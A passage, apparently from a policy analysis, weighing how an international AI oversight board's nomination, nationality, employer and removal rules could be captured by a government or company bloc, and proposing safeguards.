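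The fourth scheme takes nomination away from governments. A search committee advertises the posts, interviews applicants and appoints the members. No country, including a leading AI state, can have more than one national on the board.

This is the hardest of the four schemes to capture seat by seat, but its weak point is the committee. If the committee has seven members and decides by majority, four members friendly to a government can fill every vacancy on the board. A government would gain more by capturing the committee than by winning any one board seat, so it would concentrate its efforts there. Having several bodies choose the committee members, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* does for the veto body itself, would force a government to influence several of those bodies. The committee members' terms could also end on different dates.

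The nationality cap still allows four members from four countries to have worked for the same American company. On the UN's AI panel, for example, none of the technology-company employees is American. The board's chance of stopping a dangerous run is 0.87, as calculated above, if the four merely think alike, but it falls to 0.33 if they also want to protect the company. Limits on how many members share a recent employer, and on how many have worked in the same country, would prevent this.

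Rules on removal can let a bloc with a blocking share take complete control of the board. Rosenbacke et al. allow only a majority of a member's colleagues to dismiss that member, which protects members well from governments and funders. On a nine-member board, that majority is five of eight, so a bloc of five could dismiss the other four members one at a time. If the bloc's allies also controlled the search committee, they could choose the replacements.
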